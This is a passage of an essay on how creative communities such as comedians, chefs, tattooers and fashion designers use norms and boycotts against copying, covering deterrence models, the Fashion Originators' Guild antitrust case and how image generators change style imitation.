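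Fashion designers have the weakest rules of all. In *The Knockoff Economy*, the law professors Kal Raustiala and Christopher Sprigman argue that norms do not stop copying in fashion, but that designers keep producing new work because customers tire of the old. Tushnet's review of the book points out that the business is spread around the world and that many of its members need not care what the others think, so designers may dislike copying but be unable to punish it. American designers did organise a guild against copyists in the 1930s.

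### Credit and common property

| Community | Exact copying | Close variation | Manner or style | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tattooers (custom designs) | Forbidden | Forbidden if very close, otherwise disputed | Free | Expected |
| Graffiti writers | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the writer adds something | Personal lettering style protected, shared styles free | Makes borrowing more acceptable |
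| Fan fiction writers | Forbidden | Expected to ask other fans first, but disputed | No rule reported | Required |
| New York theatre professionals | Forbidden | Frowned on if the borrowing is recognisable | No rule reported | Part of one legal settlement |
| Fashion designers | Widely tolerated | Widely tolerated | Widely tolerated | No rule reported |

"No rule reported" doesn't necessarily mean "free", because the researchers may not have asked. Still, the table fits what Perzanowski and Darling found across their collection. They write that in communities that rely on norms, an expectation of credit is "nearly universal", and so are rules that keep building blocks and stock elements available to everyone. Tattooers' roses and graffiti writers' arrows are examples of such elements.

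A norm against any imitation of an artist's style would therefore be stricter than the rules most of these communities apply to their own members. Graffiti writers come closest to such a norm, but even they let a writer start from someone else's style as long as he changes it. Artists who want a complete ban on style imitation by AI would have to explain why a young tattooer may imitate a style but a hobbyist with an image generator may not.

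Creative communities' tolerance of human imitators is poor evidence that they would accept mechanical ones. Tattooers let others follow a pioneer's style so that they can find their own, and graffiti writers allow sketchbook copying because it teaches beginners to paint. Someone who types Rutkowski's name into Midjourney is usually not learning to paint. Tattooers also justify their copying from paintings by the skilled handwork involved, and one told Perzanowski, "I'm not a photocopier." The studies of both groups also date from before image generators were widely available, when few people could imitate a good artist and communities had little need of a rule against it. But artists who want to forbid mechanical imitation would be making a new rule, and they could not honestly present it as an existing custom.

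Rules about credit and false authorship have much firmer precedents. Suppose somebody generates a dragon in Rutkowski's style. If he posts it with a note that a machine made it in imitation of Rutkowski, he has met the usual demand for credit. If he sells it as his own painting, he comes close to what fans call plagiarism. If he signs it with Rutkowski's name, he is doing what graffiti writers forbid with their rule against writing another writer's tag. Fans' distrust of selling fan fiction is some precedent for treating a game studio more strictly than a hobbyist, though their acceptance of fan art sales is a precedent against it.

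Credit may help illustrators less than it helps fans. A fan whose name appears on a remix may gain readers, who can see which story is hers. But a search for the illustrator Kelly McKernan's name turned up an AI imitation. If the norm were only to name the artist, users who followed it could attach McKernan's name to many more such pictures. To prevent this, users would also have to say, just as prominently, that the artist had no part in the picture, and search engines would have to separate imitations from the artist's own work.

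## What makes a sanction strong enough to deter copying?

A comedian who steals a rival's best ten minutes benefits right away, perhaps with a stronger set and a better-paid booking. If other comics find out, he loses invitations and recommendations more slowly. The threat of that loss will stop him only if the loss he expects from punishment is at least as large as his gain from copying (the deterrence condition).

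### Working out the loss

Let g be the one-time gain from copying, and v the value of one month in good standing with colleagues. For a comic, v is the monthly value of the bookings, introductions and companionship he would lose if other comics shunned him. He would lose v every month, starting next month.

Most people care slightly less about next month than about this one, so economists multiply next month's loss by a number between 0 and 1, written δ (delta). The loss in the month after that counts for δ²v, and so on. The whole series, δv + δ²v + δ³v and onwards, adds up to δv/(1 − δ). If p is the chance that colleagues catch the copyist and punish him, copying does not pay when

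p × δv/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

In an invented example, good standing is worth $1,000 a month, δ is 0.99, and the stolen material would bring in $5,000. Permanent shunning then costs $1,000 × 0.99/0.01 = $99,000, so deterring the theft requires about a 5% chance of punishment ($5,000/$99,000).

Bendor and Swistak note in *The Evolution of Norms* (2001) that δ can represent impatience, the chance that two people will deal with each other again, or both. If it represents only that chance, a δ of 0.99 means that dealings last 100 months on average, a little over eight years. The result is sensitive to δ and to how long the shunning lasts.

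| Illustrative case (gain from copying: $5,000) | Loss if punished | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month, δ = 0.99, shunned for good | $99,000 | 5% |
| Same, but shunned for one year | $11,200 | 44% |
| Same, but shunned for six months | $5,800 | 86% |
| $1,000 a month, δ = 0.90, shunned for good | $9,000 | 56% |
| $40 a month, δ = 0.99, shunned for good | $3,960 | More than 100% |

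The fourth case might be a comic who expects to leave the business within a year. In the last case, v is near zero, so no chance of detection is high enough to deter copying. If good standing is worth less than about $50 a month, even certain punishment costs the copyist less than the $5,000 he gains.

Only the part of a person's living that colleagues can take away counts towards v, and this may be small even for someone rich. A comic with his own television show depends more on viewers and the network than on other comics' goodwill. Fauchart and von Hippel, drawing on research into groups, write that very high-status members often conform less than others, as do low-status members who aren't committed to staying. Guilt lowers g even when nobody finds out, because someone ashamed of stolen material enjoys it less.

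### Punishing the wrong person

Gossip also harms people who have copied nothing, like the comic who had a tape of himself telling the joke before his supposed victim did. Let q be the chance that colleagues punish someone innocent. An honest comic then faces an expected loss as well, so only the extra risk that comes from copying deters him. The condition becomes

(p − q) × δv/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

With the same figures, if copyists face a 10% chance of punishment and innocent people face a 4% chance, copying adds 6 percentage points of risk. That is an expected loss of $5,940, which is more than the $5,000 gain. If innocent people face a 6% chance, copying adds only 4 points, an expected loss of $3,960, and is profitable. Comics catch just as many thieves in both cases, but in the second they punish more innocent people.

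This example counts the risk of false accusation only once. If an honest comic faced a 4% risk every month, his good standing would last about two years on average and be worth roughly $20,000. Deterring the theft would then require a 29% chance of punishing the thief. Unreliable gossip therefore weakens deterrence both by narrowing the gap between p and q and by making a good reputation less valuable.

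Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, derive the same p − q result for courts and credit it to the economist Ivan Png. They then ran two laboratory experiments in which participants chose whether to steal from one another, knowing how likely the guilty were to escape punishment and the innocent to be punished. Both mistakes encouraged theft, but punishing the innocent did so more. A wrongly punished person has no stolen gains to cushion the loss, and most people mind losing a given sum more when they have less. The difference disappeared once the two economists allowed for this and held the expected benefit of theft constant.

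They also report Henrik Lando's objection that a thief may be as likely as anyone else to be blamed for somebody else's theft. That risk doesn't depend on his own conduct, so it gives him no reason to steal. By this argument q should cover only accusations about thefts that never happened. Lando's objection helps comedians little, because in many of their doubtful cases no theft took place. Two comics think of the same joke, and one calls the other a thief.

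False accusations also do harm that the condition leaves out. Rizzolli and Stanca cite earlier work showing that legal errors discourage people from useful activities. Similarly, a comic who fears an accusation may drop his own joke about airports because a better-known comic has one too.

### Who pays for the punishment?

Someone has to notice the copying and respond to it, and responding can be expensive. Posner and Rasmusen's *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* sorts sanctions into automatic ones, guilt, shame, informational ones, and two costly kinds, in which one person or many people give something up to punish the offender. An informational sanction works because the breach reveals something unwelcome about the offender to others. A chef who withholds a recipe from a likely copyist is protecting himself, so he needs no further reason to do it. A comic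 who gives up a night's pay to avoid appearing with a thief punishes him at his own expense, and most of the benefit goes to other comics.

Bendor and Swistak ask why anyone would punish a person for cheating someone else. Suppose A, B and C all deal with one another, and A starts cheating B. If C punishes A, C risks a good relationship with A. C would rather leave the punishing to someone else, and so would everyone in C's position.

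They show what follows with a game in which people meet repeatedly in pairs and each chooses whether to help the other. If both help, each scores 3, and if both refuse, each scores 1. If only one helps, the helper scores 0 and the other scores 5. Suppose everybody plays tit for tat, helping at first and then doing whatever the other player did last time. A few players then drift into a more tolerant habit, retaliating only after two refusals in a row. Nobody notices, because everyone is still helping everyone.

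Then a newcomer arrives who refuses the first time and plays tit for tat afterwards. The strict players retaliate, the newcomer retaliates in turn, and they keep trading refusals, averaging 2.5 points a round. The tolerant players ignore the first refusal and score 3 a round from then on. They do better because they leave the punishing to the strict players. If people imitate whoever is doing best, everyone soon becomes tolerant and nobody punishes a first offence.

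Bendor and Swistak proved that this weakness is general. They studied repeated dealings between pairs of people, leaving aside rules that involve chance. If the future matters enough, no rule is fully secure when people respond only to their own history with someone, because some small mix of newcomers can always make another rule more rewarding. A secure rule must have bystanders punish offenders too, but then somebody has to punish any bystander who doesn't, and somebody has to punish anyone who lets that bystander off.

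They escape the regress with a rule they call conformity. Everyone starts as a friend, but anyone who even once helps a foe or fails to help a friend becomes a foe for good. Members need to know only who is a friend today and what each friend has just done, and they can learn most of this from gossip. Punishing is in a bystander's own interest, because helping a foe would make the bystander one too.

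Among comedians, the strict version of this norm would mean shunning a thief and every comic who kept sharing a bill with him. Oliar and Sprigman's interviewees described a milder sanction, in which comics refused to appear with thieves. The strict version would be brutal wherever people make mistakes, since one false accusation would get an innocent comic shunned, along with every friend who stood by him. Bendor and Swistak say a norm can be secure without being so unforgiving.

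However, they prove that in games where both players have the same options, a secure rule exists only if a player being punished by the others scores less, even when he does the best he can, than he would in good standing. A person with v near zero does not meet this condition. They also show that a group can get stuck with a rule that leaves it worse off than it could be, although such rules are easier to dislodge than good ones. Firm enforcement of a norm is therefore weak evidence that the norm benefits the community.

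Outside the model, bystanders do punish. Fauchart and von Hippel mention the Maghribi traders, merchants who employed agents in distant lands and would not hire an agent who had cheated any trader in their group. Refusing to hire a known cheat requires little sacrifice and is sensible anyway. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues reviewed ethnographers' accounts of 60 largely nonindustrial societies and found punishment by third parties in about 94% of them, compared with 67% for retaliation by victims. But they count punishment by institutions together with punishment by ordinary members, so the figure does not show that people without an official role will punish when it requires a sacrifice. They found people punishing on behalf of friends or allies in fewer than one society in ten.

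### Ranchers, comedians and strangers

Punishment is easier and more effective among people who deal with each other in many parts of their lives. In *Of Coase & Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) studied disputes over straying cattle in Shasta County, in rural northern California. The law makes cattle owners liable for trespass in some areas of the county and generally not in others. Ellickson found nobody there who knew the legal rules completely, and residents mostly ignored them. Nearly everyone agreed that owners should be responsible for their animals wherever they strayed.

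The ranchers also agreed that a good neighbour puts up with minor damage. Deer eat the grass anyway, and most people expect their own animals to get loose sometimes. A resident who finds a stray cow calls the owner, who apologises and fetches it. People keep a rough mental account of who owes whom, so they don't have to punish every breach.

Such accounts work because neighbours share water supplies, repair fences together, staff the volunteer fire department and expect to keep doing so. A rancher who loses his neighbours' goodwill over cattle loses it in all these matters, which makes v large, and families who have stayed for generations put a high weight on the future. When rancher Frank Ellis's cattle ate $300 to $500 worth of Larry Brennan's hay, Brennan turned down Ellis's offer to replace it. He partly blamed himself for stacking the hay on unfenced land, but he also preferred to have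 Ellis in his debt.

Residents first responded to serious offenders with gossip, which usually worked. One man deliberately gossiped about an owner who had been rude when collecting his stray animals, and got an apology. If gossip failed, people might drive the animals somewhere inconvenient or threaten to kill them. They could also report the owner to the county, ask him for compensation or, as a last resort, make a formal legal claim.

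Ellis was the exception. His neighbours saw that he did not care what they thought of him, so they complained to the county cattlemen's association, expecting him to care what other big ranchers thought. He did not care about their opinion either, and the association's president explained that Ellis, who had lived there for ten years, had not been in the county "all that long". Because Ellis cared so little about his reputation, complaining to a larger audience made no difference. Harsher forms of self-help did not depend on his caring. Shooting a rancher's cow deprives him of it whatever he thinks of his neighbour, though it is a crime in California.

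Legal scholars call a community like this close-knit, meaning that power is spread widely among its members and news of bad behaviour travels easily between them. Comedians are too scattered for that, so Oliar and Sprigman describe them as an intermediate-knit group, a term they take from the law professor Lior Strahilevitz. In such a group, strangers deal with each other, but people they know are around them. Two comics who have never met may share a bill, and each has friends who will hear about it if one steals from the other.

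Strahilevitz calls a group loose-knit when its members do not expect to meet again or cannot find out how others have behaved. Gossip has little force there, since p, v and δ are all likely to be low. Cooperation can still survive in some cases. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example in which people who keep changing partners go on cooperating although each knows only his own experience. The threat of contagion deters them from cheating, since anyone who is cheated begins to cheat others until the cheating reaches the person who started it. Comedians would have to answer one theft by stealing from everybody, which would defeat the purpose of protecting jokes.

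*Social Norms as a Substitute for Law* (Druzin) proposes that policymakers use the intensity of repeated dealings to judge where they can rely on norms and cut back regulation. Intense dealings raise v and δ, but they don't ensure that anyone can recognise copying or tell the guilty from the innocent. Two groups with equally intense dealings could therefore differ greatly in how well they protect creative work.

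### What Italian chefs would do to a copyist

The management scholars Di Stefano, King and Verona tested how the drawbacks of punishing affect professionals who already have norms against copying. For their 2015 study, which Todesco summarises in *Crime and Punishment in Gourmet Cuisine Kitchens*, they interviewed 23 chefs, then surveyed every chef in the Italian edition of the Michelin guide and received 534 complete replies. The survey was a scenario experiment, in which the researchers varied the details of an imagined situation and asked the chefs what they would do.

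The Italian chefs had the same three norms as the French ones, and they expected credit to appear on the menu. They punished offenders by refusing to share knowledge with them again, cutting off practical help such as lending ingredients or staff, and gossiping about them.

Chefs' propensity to punish was 17.2% lower when the offender had a good reputation. In the invented example with a 4% risk for innocent people, the expected loss from stealing was $5,940. If that loss fell by the same proportion, it would be about $4,920, and a theft that gained $5,000 would become profitable. Chefs' propensity to punish was 18.4% higher when the offender worked nearby and was therefore more of a competitor. Some tattooers felt much the same about "a guy down the street".

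The main drawback Italian chefs saw in punishing was that other chefs were apt to treat the punishment itself as a breach. This is nearly the opposite of what Bendor and Swistak's theory requires, which is that bystanders in a secure group get into trouble for failing to punish.

But in interviews, some chefs became furious about serious breaches and seemed to forget the downsides of punishment. Copying a signature dish provoked more anger than copying a technique, which most diners and critics never see. Such anger may help a norm survive, since an angry chef will punish a breach even when he gains nothing by doing so.

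The chefs were also 18.2% less inclined to share knowledge when their propensity to punish was above the median. Todesco's explanation is that a chef who expects to feel bound to punish a colleague avoids the trouble by telling him nothing. Some chefs may also be warier than others, and so both slower to share and quicker to punish.

This experiment gives firmer evidence about motives than the French questionnaire because the researchers controlled the offender's reputation and location. But the Italian chefs were only imagining what they would do, and Garfield and colleagues warn that such studies can suffer from hypothetical bias and from people's wish to give a respectable answer. If chefs punish less readily in practice than they say they would, the real chance of punishment is even lower.

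A companion paper, Di Stefano, King and Verona's *Kitchen Confidential* (2013), reports a field experiment with more than 500 Italian chefs. It confirmed that norms matter to chefs' willingness to share knowledge, but found that norms do not fully replace other ways of protecting it. Chefs can also keep secret the parts of a recipe that diners cannot taste, but illustrators have to show their pictures to sell them.

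## When have such norms failed?

American comedians once took each other's jokes openly. The norms against joke theft that working comics described to Oliar and Sprigman, enforced by shunning and refused bookings, began to form only in the early 1960s. Elsewhere, norms that once worked have lost their force because offenders were outside the group, companies took over the work, or a court stopped the enforcement.

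### Vaudeville and after

Vaudeville, a variety show made up of short acts, was the main American popular entertainment of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The comedian George Burns recalled a theatre manager in North Dakota who put up a sign listing about 100 jokes that his audience had already heard. He said that nobody told those jokes there, but every comic copied them down to use at the next booking. Alexander Byers, who traded as the Chicago Manuscript Company, sold anyone a script of any current act. "Cohen on the Telephone", a routine about a man whose Yiddish accent causes misunderstandings on a call, became the first comedy record to sell over a million copies. Rival labels released exact imitations and sequels, and Oliar and Sprigman found no sign that anybody sued or threatened to.

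They suggest two reasons why nobody complained. Some comics told the same joke much better than others, so a stolen text was worth little without the talent to deliver it. The two dominant theatre chains also hired their acts through a single agency, the United Booking Office, which avoided booking two versions of a routine in the same place within a short time. A copyist therefore seldom took work from the person he had copied. This booking system protected comics without any norm, but it also gave the theatre owners a great deal of power over them.

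Vaudeville declined around 1930, and comics moved to radio, nightclubs and hotels, where they needed far more material. Phyllis Diller could deliver twelve punchlines a minute for an hour, and kept a file of over 50,000 jokes, about half of them from writers she used. She also cut out hundreds of panels of "The Lockhorns", a newspaper comic strip about an unhappy marriage, and mounted them on index cards. They seem to have inspired some of her jokes about her fictional husband. By this time a few comics had begun to grumble about theft, but not very seriously. Ed Wynn called Milton Berle the "Thief of Bad Gags", and Berle worked the accusation into his act, once saying that he had dropped his pencil because the comic before him was so funny.

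Joke theft was easy to detect in those years, since a dozen comics might sit in the audience taking notes on opening day at the big New York theatres. But there was little reason to punish a thief, because jokes about mothers-in-law were common stock and the victim had probably borrowed his jokes too.

This changed when Mort Sahl, Lenny Bruce and others began to write their own material about politics, sex and their lives. Bruce had started out with other people's impressions and jokes. A personal story is worth more to the comic who wrote it, and its theft is easier to spot. One of Oliar and Sprigman's interviewees used to joke about riding the subway and could never show that anyone had copied him, because everyone joked about the subway. Once he had developed his own way of talking about the news, a copy would have been obvious.

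Oliar and Sprigman think that the norm and the new kind of comedy encouraged each other, and that the individualism of the 1960s and the end of censorship also played a part. They argue more generally that people invest in whatever others cannot easily take. Comics of Berle's generation worked on timing and delivery because rivals would soon have any new joke, while modern comics put more work into the writing. This is an inference from the history of one art form, but it suggests that free imitation might change what artists make without reducing how much they make. Illustrators, for example, might put less effort into developing a recognisable style.

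The older conditions survive in parts of modern comedy. Few comics see what a colleague performs on a cruise ship or at a company dinner, and some bookers who hear about theft don't mind it. "A promoter doesn't care if you're stealing somebody else's material," the comedian Earl Burks complained in 1991. Mark Breslin, who owned several clubs, was stricter. He told the *Toronto Star* in 2006 that he warned a comic for the first theft and fired him for the second.

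More recent evidence suggests that punishment is unreliable even in the clubs. Hopper (2024), in *Copyright Is a Joke*, surveyed 21 professional comedians in New York. About a quarter said that nothing had happened after accusations of theft. When comedians did respond, they most often condemned the thief privately among colleagues, and none of the 21 thought this was enough to enforce the rule consistently. The sample is small and comes from one city, and people who care about joke theft may have been more likely to answer. But the complaints fit Hopper's point that a thief can escape the worst sanctions by changing a few words or taking only jokes about experiences that everybody shares. Although comedians forbid taking ideas, they can enforce that rule only when they feel sure that someone has broken it.

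Hopper also found that more than half of the comics wanted some additional legal protection, although the great majority were hesitant about suing anyone.

### The joke aggregators

Comedians have even less power over people who never perform. In the 2010s some Instagram users built large audiences by reposting other people's jokes and pictures, and then sold advertising. The comedy news site The Comic's Comic (2015) followed the rise of one of them, who called himself The Fat Jew. He had nearly half a million followers in June 2014 and 5.7 million by August 2015, when he also had a book on the way and a part in a television series.

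Elliot Tebele ran a similar account called FuckJerry. It reached a million followers in July 2014 and published its first paid post a month later, for Burger King's chicken fries, according to Digiday's *FuckJerry*. The business grew into Jerry Media, a marketing agency with 20 staff. A joke's author could gain little from being reposted on the account. In 2015 Jen Lewis tweeted a doctored photograph of the rapper Kanye West kissing himself. According to WNYC's *Episode 904* (2019), it attracted little notice until FuckJerry reposted it without naming her, and it then became so popular that somebody spray-painted it on a wall in Australia.

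The campaign against FuckJerry began with Megh Wright, who covered comedy for the website Vulture. She noticed that Comedy Central was advertising on the account, and kept tweeting about it until comedians joined in, using the hashtag #FuckFuckJerry and asking their fans to unfollow the account. Patton Oswalt, Amy Schumer and John Mulaney took part, according to TheWrap's *Amy Schumer, John Mulaney Support Boycott of Jerry Media Over Lifted Jokes*, and Mulaney said that the account had stolen from him. Tim Heidecker recorded a song about it. The timing helped, because Jerry Media had just co-produced a Netflix documentary about the failed Fyre Festival, and the hashtag spread after its release, according to Sorto's *This is why people want you to unfollow Fuck Jerry*.

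Within weeks the account had lost some 300,000 followers, and Comedy Central had stopped advertising on it, according to Horowitz-Ghazi's *Instagram Account Hit With Shame Campaign After It Steals Jokes* (2019). Tebele apologised to anyone who felt wronged. He also promised to post only material whose creators he could identify, and to ask their permission first. In principle, this went further than the credit that most creative communities demand.

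But the account, which had over 14 million followers, had lost only about 2% of them. The campaign had not secured payment for the writers, though Horowitz-Ghazi reported that Wright hoped this would come next. A year later, Pham (2020) wrote in *Intellectual Property in Stand-Up Comedy* that the account had 14.4 million followers and was still growing. Pham also wrote that it was still appropriating jokes, though with credit, which Tebele himself had said was no longer enough. A man named Coker also sued the account's owners for posting his picture of a text-message exchange without consent, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Popular meme account sued for copyright infringement and other claims*. He sued after Tebele announced the new policy, although the post may have predated it.

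The comedians could take very little away from Tebele directly. He wanted followers and advertisers, not a place on the bill or an introduction to a booker, so the loss of good standing that deters a working comic hardly mattered to him. Comedy Central had reason to listen to comedians because it depends on them, but Burger King did not. Most of his followers had come for the jokes and did not care who had written them.

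Pham distinguishes this kind of social pressure from the norm among comedians. A comic who admitted stealing and promised to stop would still risk exclusion, whereas Tebele went on running a successful business. The distinction seems too sharp, since the comedians were plainly trying to enforce their own rule, but the results did differ. The pressure was also hard to sustain. Gossip in a club takes no effort and never stops, while this campaign needed a journalist, a dozen or so celebrities and a fortunate news story to turn away a small share of one account's audience.

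Tebele defended himself by saying that there were no well-established norms about reposting when he began. The excuse was convenient, but people who shared memes probably did have looser habits than professional joke writers. Comedians were applying their own group's rule to an outsider, and he accepted it only because he was threatened with losing income.

Pham sees more use for copyright against aggregators than in the clubs, because aggregators usually repost a joke word for word, while rival comics rewrite it. American law also lets copyright owners get a copied work taken off a website by sending the site a notice, without going to court, though many comedians don't know this. But comedians have this option because aggregators copy particular works, and an illustrator whose style someone imitates doesn't have it.

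### Physicians and patents

Tebele still needed other people to write the jokes. When outsiders can do the creative work themselves, a profession's norms may no longer govern that work. Strandburg's *Derogatory to Professional Character?* traces this process in American medicine, where the norm forbade physicians from claiming ownership of an invention. Physicians expected one another to share discoveries and accept reputation as the reward. This rule was the opposite of the comedians', but physicians enforced it in much the same way, by denying recognition and support to those who broke it.

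The American Medical Association adopted the rule in writing when it was founded in 1847. Its code of ethics called it "derogatory to professional character" to hold a patent on a surgical instrument or medicine. The profession was then quarrelling over anaesthesia. William Morton, a Boston dentist, had used ether to pull a tooth painlessly in September 1846, and he and Charles Jackson, a Harvard lecturer, obtained a patent six weeks later. Morton advertised licences to surgeons for a quarter of their fees. Josiah Flagg, a well-known dentist, replied in print that if the secret substance was only ether, he would use it without paying. Most physicians also used ether without paying.

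Morton nevertheless kept many admirers. Physicians donated to a fund for him, headed by Massachusetts General Hospital, because they believed he had abandoned the patent. Then he sued the New York Eye Infirmary for infringing it, and the donors turned against him. A court declared the patent invalid in 1862. Two years later the AMA opposed his petition to Congress for compensation, partly because he had claimed a patent at all. Strandburg concludes that Morton had tried to collect both royalties and professional credit, and lost his claim to the credit by relying on the patent.

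The norm worked on Morton because he needed other physicians as customers and wanted them to honour him, but it did not work on drug companies. Strandburg writes that "community norms can only hope to govern community members." From the end of the nineteenth century, drug discovery moved out of physicians' offices and into commercial laboratories, whose owners wanted profits and had no interest in a reputation for sharing.

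The AMA kept its written ban on physicians' patents after it had stopped being useful. According to its background report on its own code, it reaffirmed the ban in 1903, 1912 and 1947 (AMA, 2022). In 1955 it allowed physicians to patent drugs and devices, as long as they didn't use the patents to obstruct research or restrict the benefits to patients. By 1977 it had also dropped these conditions for device patents. Physicians still help to invent medical devices, but they now usually need engineers and manufacturers, who expect to be paid in money.

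The norm survived for surgical techniques and other procedures, which physicians still mostly invent and use themselves. In 1990 James McFarland reported a method of cataract surgery without stitches, and many surgeons worked on improving it. One of them, Samuel Pallin, patented a particular shape of incision and demanded royalties. According to FindLaw's *Patents on Medical Procedures and The Physician Profiteer*, Pallin said he had mainly wanted credit, and had applied for the patent after failing to get his observations into a leading journal. Another surgeon, Jack Singer, who performed about 250 of the operations a year, refused to pay. He told a conference in 1994 that patents on procedures were an "insidious virus", and Pallin sued him.

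Medical associations supported Singer's defence and lobbied Congress to forbid such patents. The drug and biotechnology industry objected, and Congress passed a narrower compromise in 1996. An inventor can still patent a procedure, but can't collect damages from medical practitioners who use it or get a court order to stop them.

Strandburg suggests that a norm of sharing lasts where members can make inventions without much help from outsiders and benefit from using one another's. She says this hypothesis needs more testing. Other things changed too, including the government's growing role in checking that drugs were safe. It is also debatable how much the norm contributed to the later peace. She points out that no published court opinion considered the 1996 provision until 2008, although it contains exceptions that a determined patent owner could have tried to exploit. She attributes the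 lack of cases mostly to surgeons' fear of their colleagues' disapproval, but the provision also made most such suits pointless. Whatever its later effect, the norm did not stop Pallin, and his opponents thought they needed a statute.

When companies took over the sale of drugs, physicians kept surgery for themselves. Illustrators have no obvious equivalent. If generators made most commercial pictures, illustrators could keep their own rules, as the AMA did in 1947, but those rules would apply to fewer and fewer of the pictures people buy.

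### The Fashion Originators' Guild

In the early 1930s, American dress manufacturers had no copyrights or patents on their designs, and other firms sold cheaper copies within the same season. In 1932 a group of the manufacturers set up the Fashion Originators' Guild of America to fight what they called "style piracy", and through it they found a way to punish outsiders. Despite that term, the Guild policed copies of particular dresses, not general fashions.

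Members registered their designs with the Guild, and a Piracy Committee decided which were original. The Guild sent paid inspectors, known as shoppers, into stores around the country to look for copies. Tribunals heard disputes over whether a dress was a copy, with a right of appeal. If a shop caught selling a copy refused to stop, no member would sell it dresses of any kind or let it into the New York showrooms where buyers chose their stock. The Guild listed uncooperative shops on red cards and cooperative shops on white ones, and sent both sets to the manufacturers.

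The Guild also made sure its own members took part by auditing their books and fining those who sold to a shop on a red card. One fine was $1,500, and the Guild warned that the next would be $5,000. In Bendor and Swistak's theory, a secure norm must punish bystanders who fail to punish. The Guild punished such members, while comedians rarely punish bystanders. Some textile makers joined too, and sold cloth only to dressmakers who sold only to cooperating shops.

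The scheme depended on the members' share of the market. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1941) counted 176 manufacturers in the Guild. In 1936 they sold over 38% of women's garments in the United States with a wholesale price of at least $6.75, and over 60% of those priced from $10.75. The Guild gave lower figures for the previous year, including 42% of dresses over $10.75. By either set of figures, most better dress shops could hardly do without its members. About 12,000 retailers had signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supplies.

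In terms of the deterrence condition, the Guild had raised both the loss from punishment and the chance of detection, and its tribunals presumably reduced the risk of punishing an innocent shop. No one established how much copying fell. The Guild offered to prove that it had benefited the whole industry, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, refused to hear the evidence because it considered the boycott illegal whatever its benefits.

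Filene's, a Boston retailer, sued the Guild and lost on appeal in 1937. The FTC then ordered the Guild to end the boycott, and a different federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld the order in *Fashion Originators Guild v. Federal Trade Com'n* (1940). The Supreme Court took the case because the two courts disagreed, and in March 1941 it ruled unanimously against the Guild. It also ruled against hat makers who had run a similar scheme.

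Judge Learned Hand wrote in the appeals court's opinion that once a manufacturer offered a dress for general sale, anyone could use its design, though he conceded this might be unjust. The copyists therefore had as much right to sell in the market as the Guild did. He defined a boycott as a joint refusal to deal with one person in order to stop that person from dealing with another. The Guild's conduct fit this definition because it refused to supply shops in order to ruin the manufacturers who sold them copies. Hand held that some methods are illegal even when they improve an industry, including driving out competitors who are doing nothing unlawful.

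Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Supreme Court, relied on three statutes. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. The Clayton Act forbids selling goods on condition that the buyer won't handle a competitor's, where this may substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission Act allows the FTC to stop such schemes before they grow into monopolies. The Guild argued that it had not fixed prices, limited production or lowered quality, but Black answered that the law covered more than those three abuses. The Guild also argued that its boycott was a reasonable defence against the "devastating evils" of piracy, and he replied that its purpose was to destroy a competing kind of business. He also objected to the Guild's private courts, which he thought encroached on the powers of Congress.

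### How far the ruling binds artists' groups

The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies to agreements, so individuals may still refuse to deal if they decide on their own. An illustrator can turn down a game studio that buys AI imitations, and a comic can decline to appear with a joke thief. Competitors run a legal risk when they decide together. If an association of freelance illustrators agreed not to supply any studio that bought imitations of members' styles, it would be acting much as the Guild did. The boycott's real targets would be the sellers of imitations, who, like the dress copyists, are mostly doing something the law allows.

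Professional status would not protect the association from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that antitrust law applies to the professions, and the American Medical Association had to revise its ethical code in 1980 as a result. A good cause would not protect the association either. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court ruled against about a hundred lawyers in private practice who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until Washington, D.C., raised their fees. Employees acting through a union are largely exempt, but many illustrators are freelancers.

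Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), judges have generally condemned a boycott automatically only if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. Otherwise they weigh its effects on competition. The Guild would probably still lose under this more lenient rule. A few dozen illustrators who agreed to shun one client might well win because the client could easily hire others, but that also means their boycott would hardly hurt the client. A group's legal risk grows with its power to punish a studio.

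Boycotts by the public are legally safer. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who were demanding civil rights. The #FuckFuckJerry campaign, which mostly asked fans to stop following an account, was closer to a consumer protest than to an agreement among suppliers, though it did not demand political rights.

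Hand also left room for some joint refusals. The order did not apply where a shop knowingly bought dresses whose designs someone had obtained by crime, by breach of contract or before the manufacturer had published them. An artists' group might argue that a style model trained on unlawfully copied pictures is a similar case, but that depends on how the courts decide the pending disputes over training. Black's remark that manufacturers could not have combined against copyists even if every state had made copying unlawful also counts against it.

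Even sharing information can be risky. In a 1914 case that Hand cited against the Guild, the Supreme Court ruled against associations of lumber retailers that circulated the names of wholesalers who sold directly to consumers. No retailer had promised to stop buying from the listed wholesalers, but the Court inferred that the list was meant to make them stop. A list of studios that use AI imitations could raise the same suspicion if competing illustrators drew it up for one another, but it should raise much less if a journalist like Wright published it.

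## What does a generative model change about copying a style?

Until a few years ago, almost everyone who could imitate an illustrator's style well was an illustrator too. Learning to do it took years of practice, so an imitator usually had colleagues and clients whose opinion mattered to him. Generative models let people without such ties imitate a style. They also make it harder to show where an imitation came from and who is responsible for it.

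### How good are the imitations, and what do they cost?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from fiction. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduates of creative writing programmes and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 authors. Doctoral students in English literature chose the authors, who included Ernest Hemingway, Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Readers then compared a human's passage with an AI model's, without knowing which was which, and judged which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

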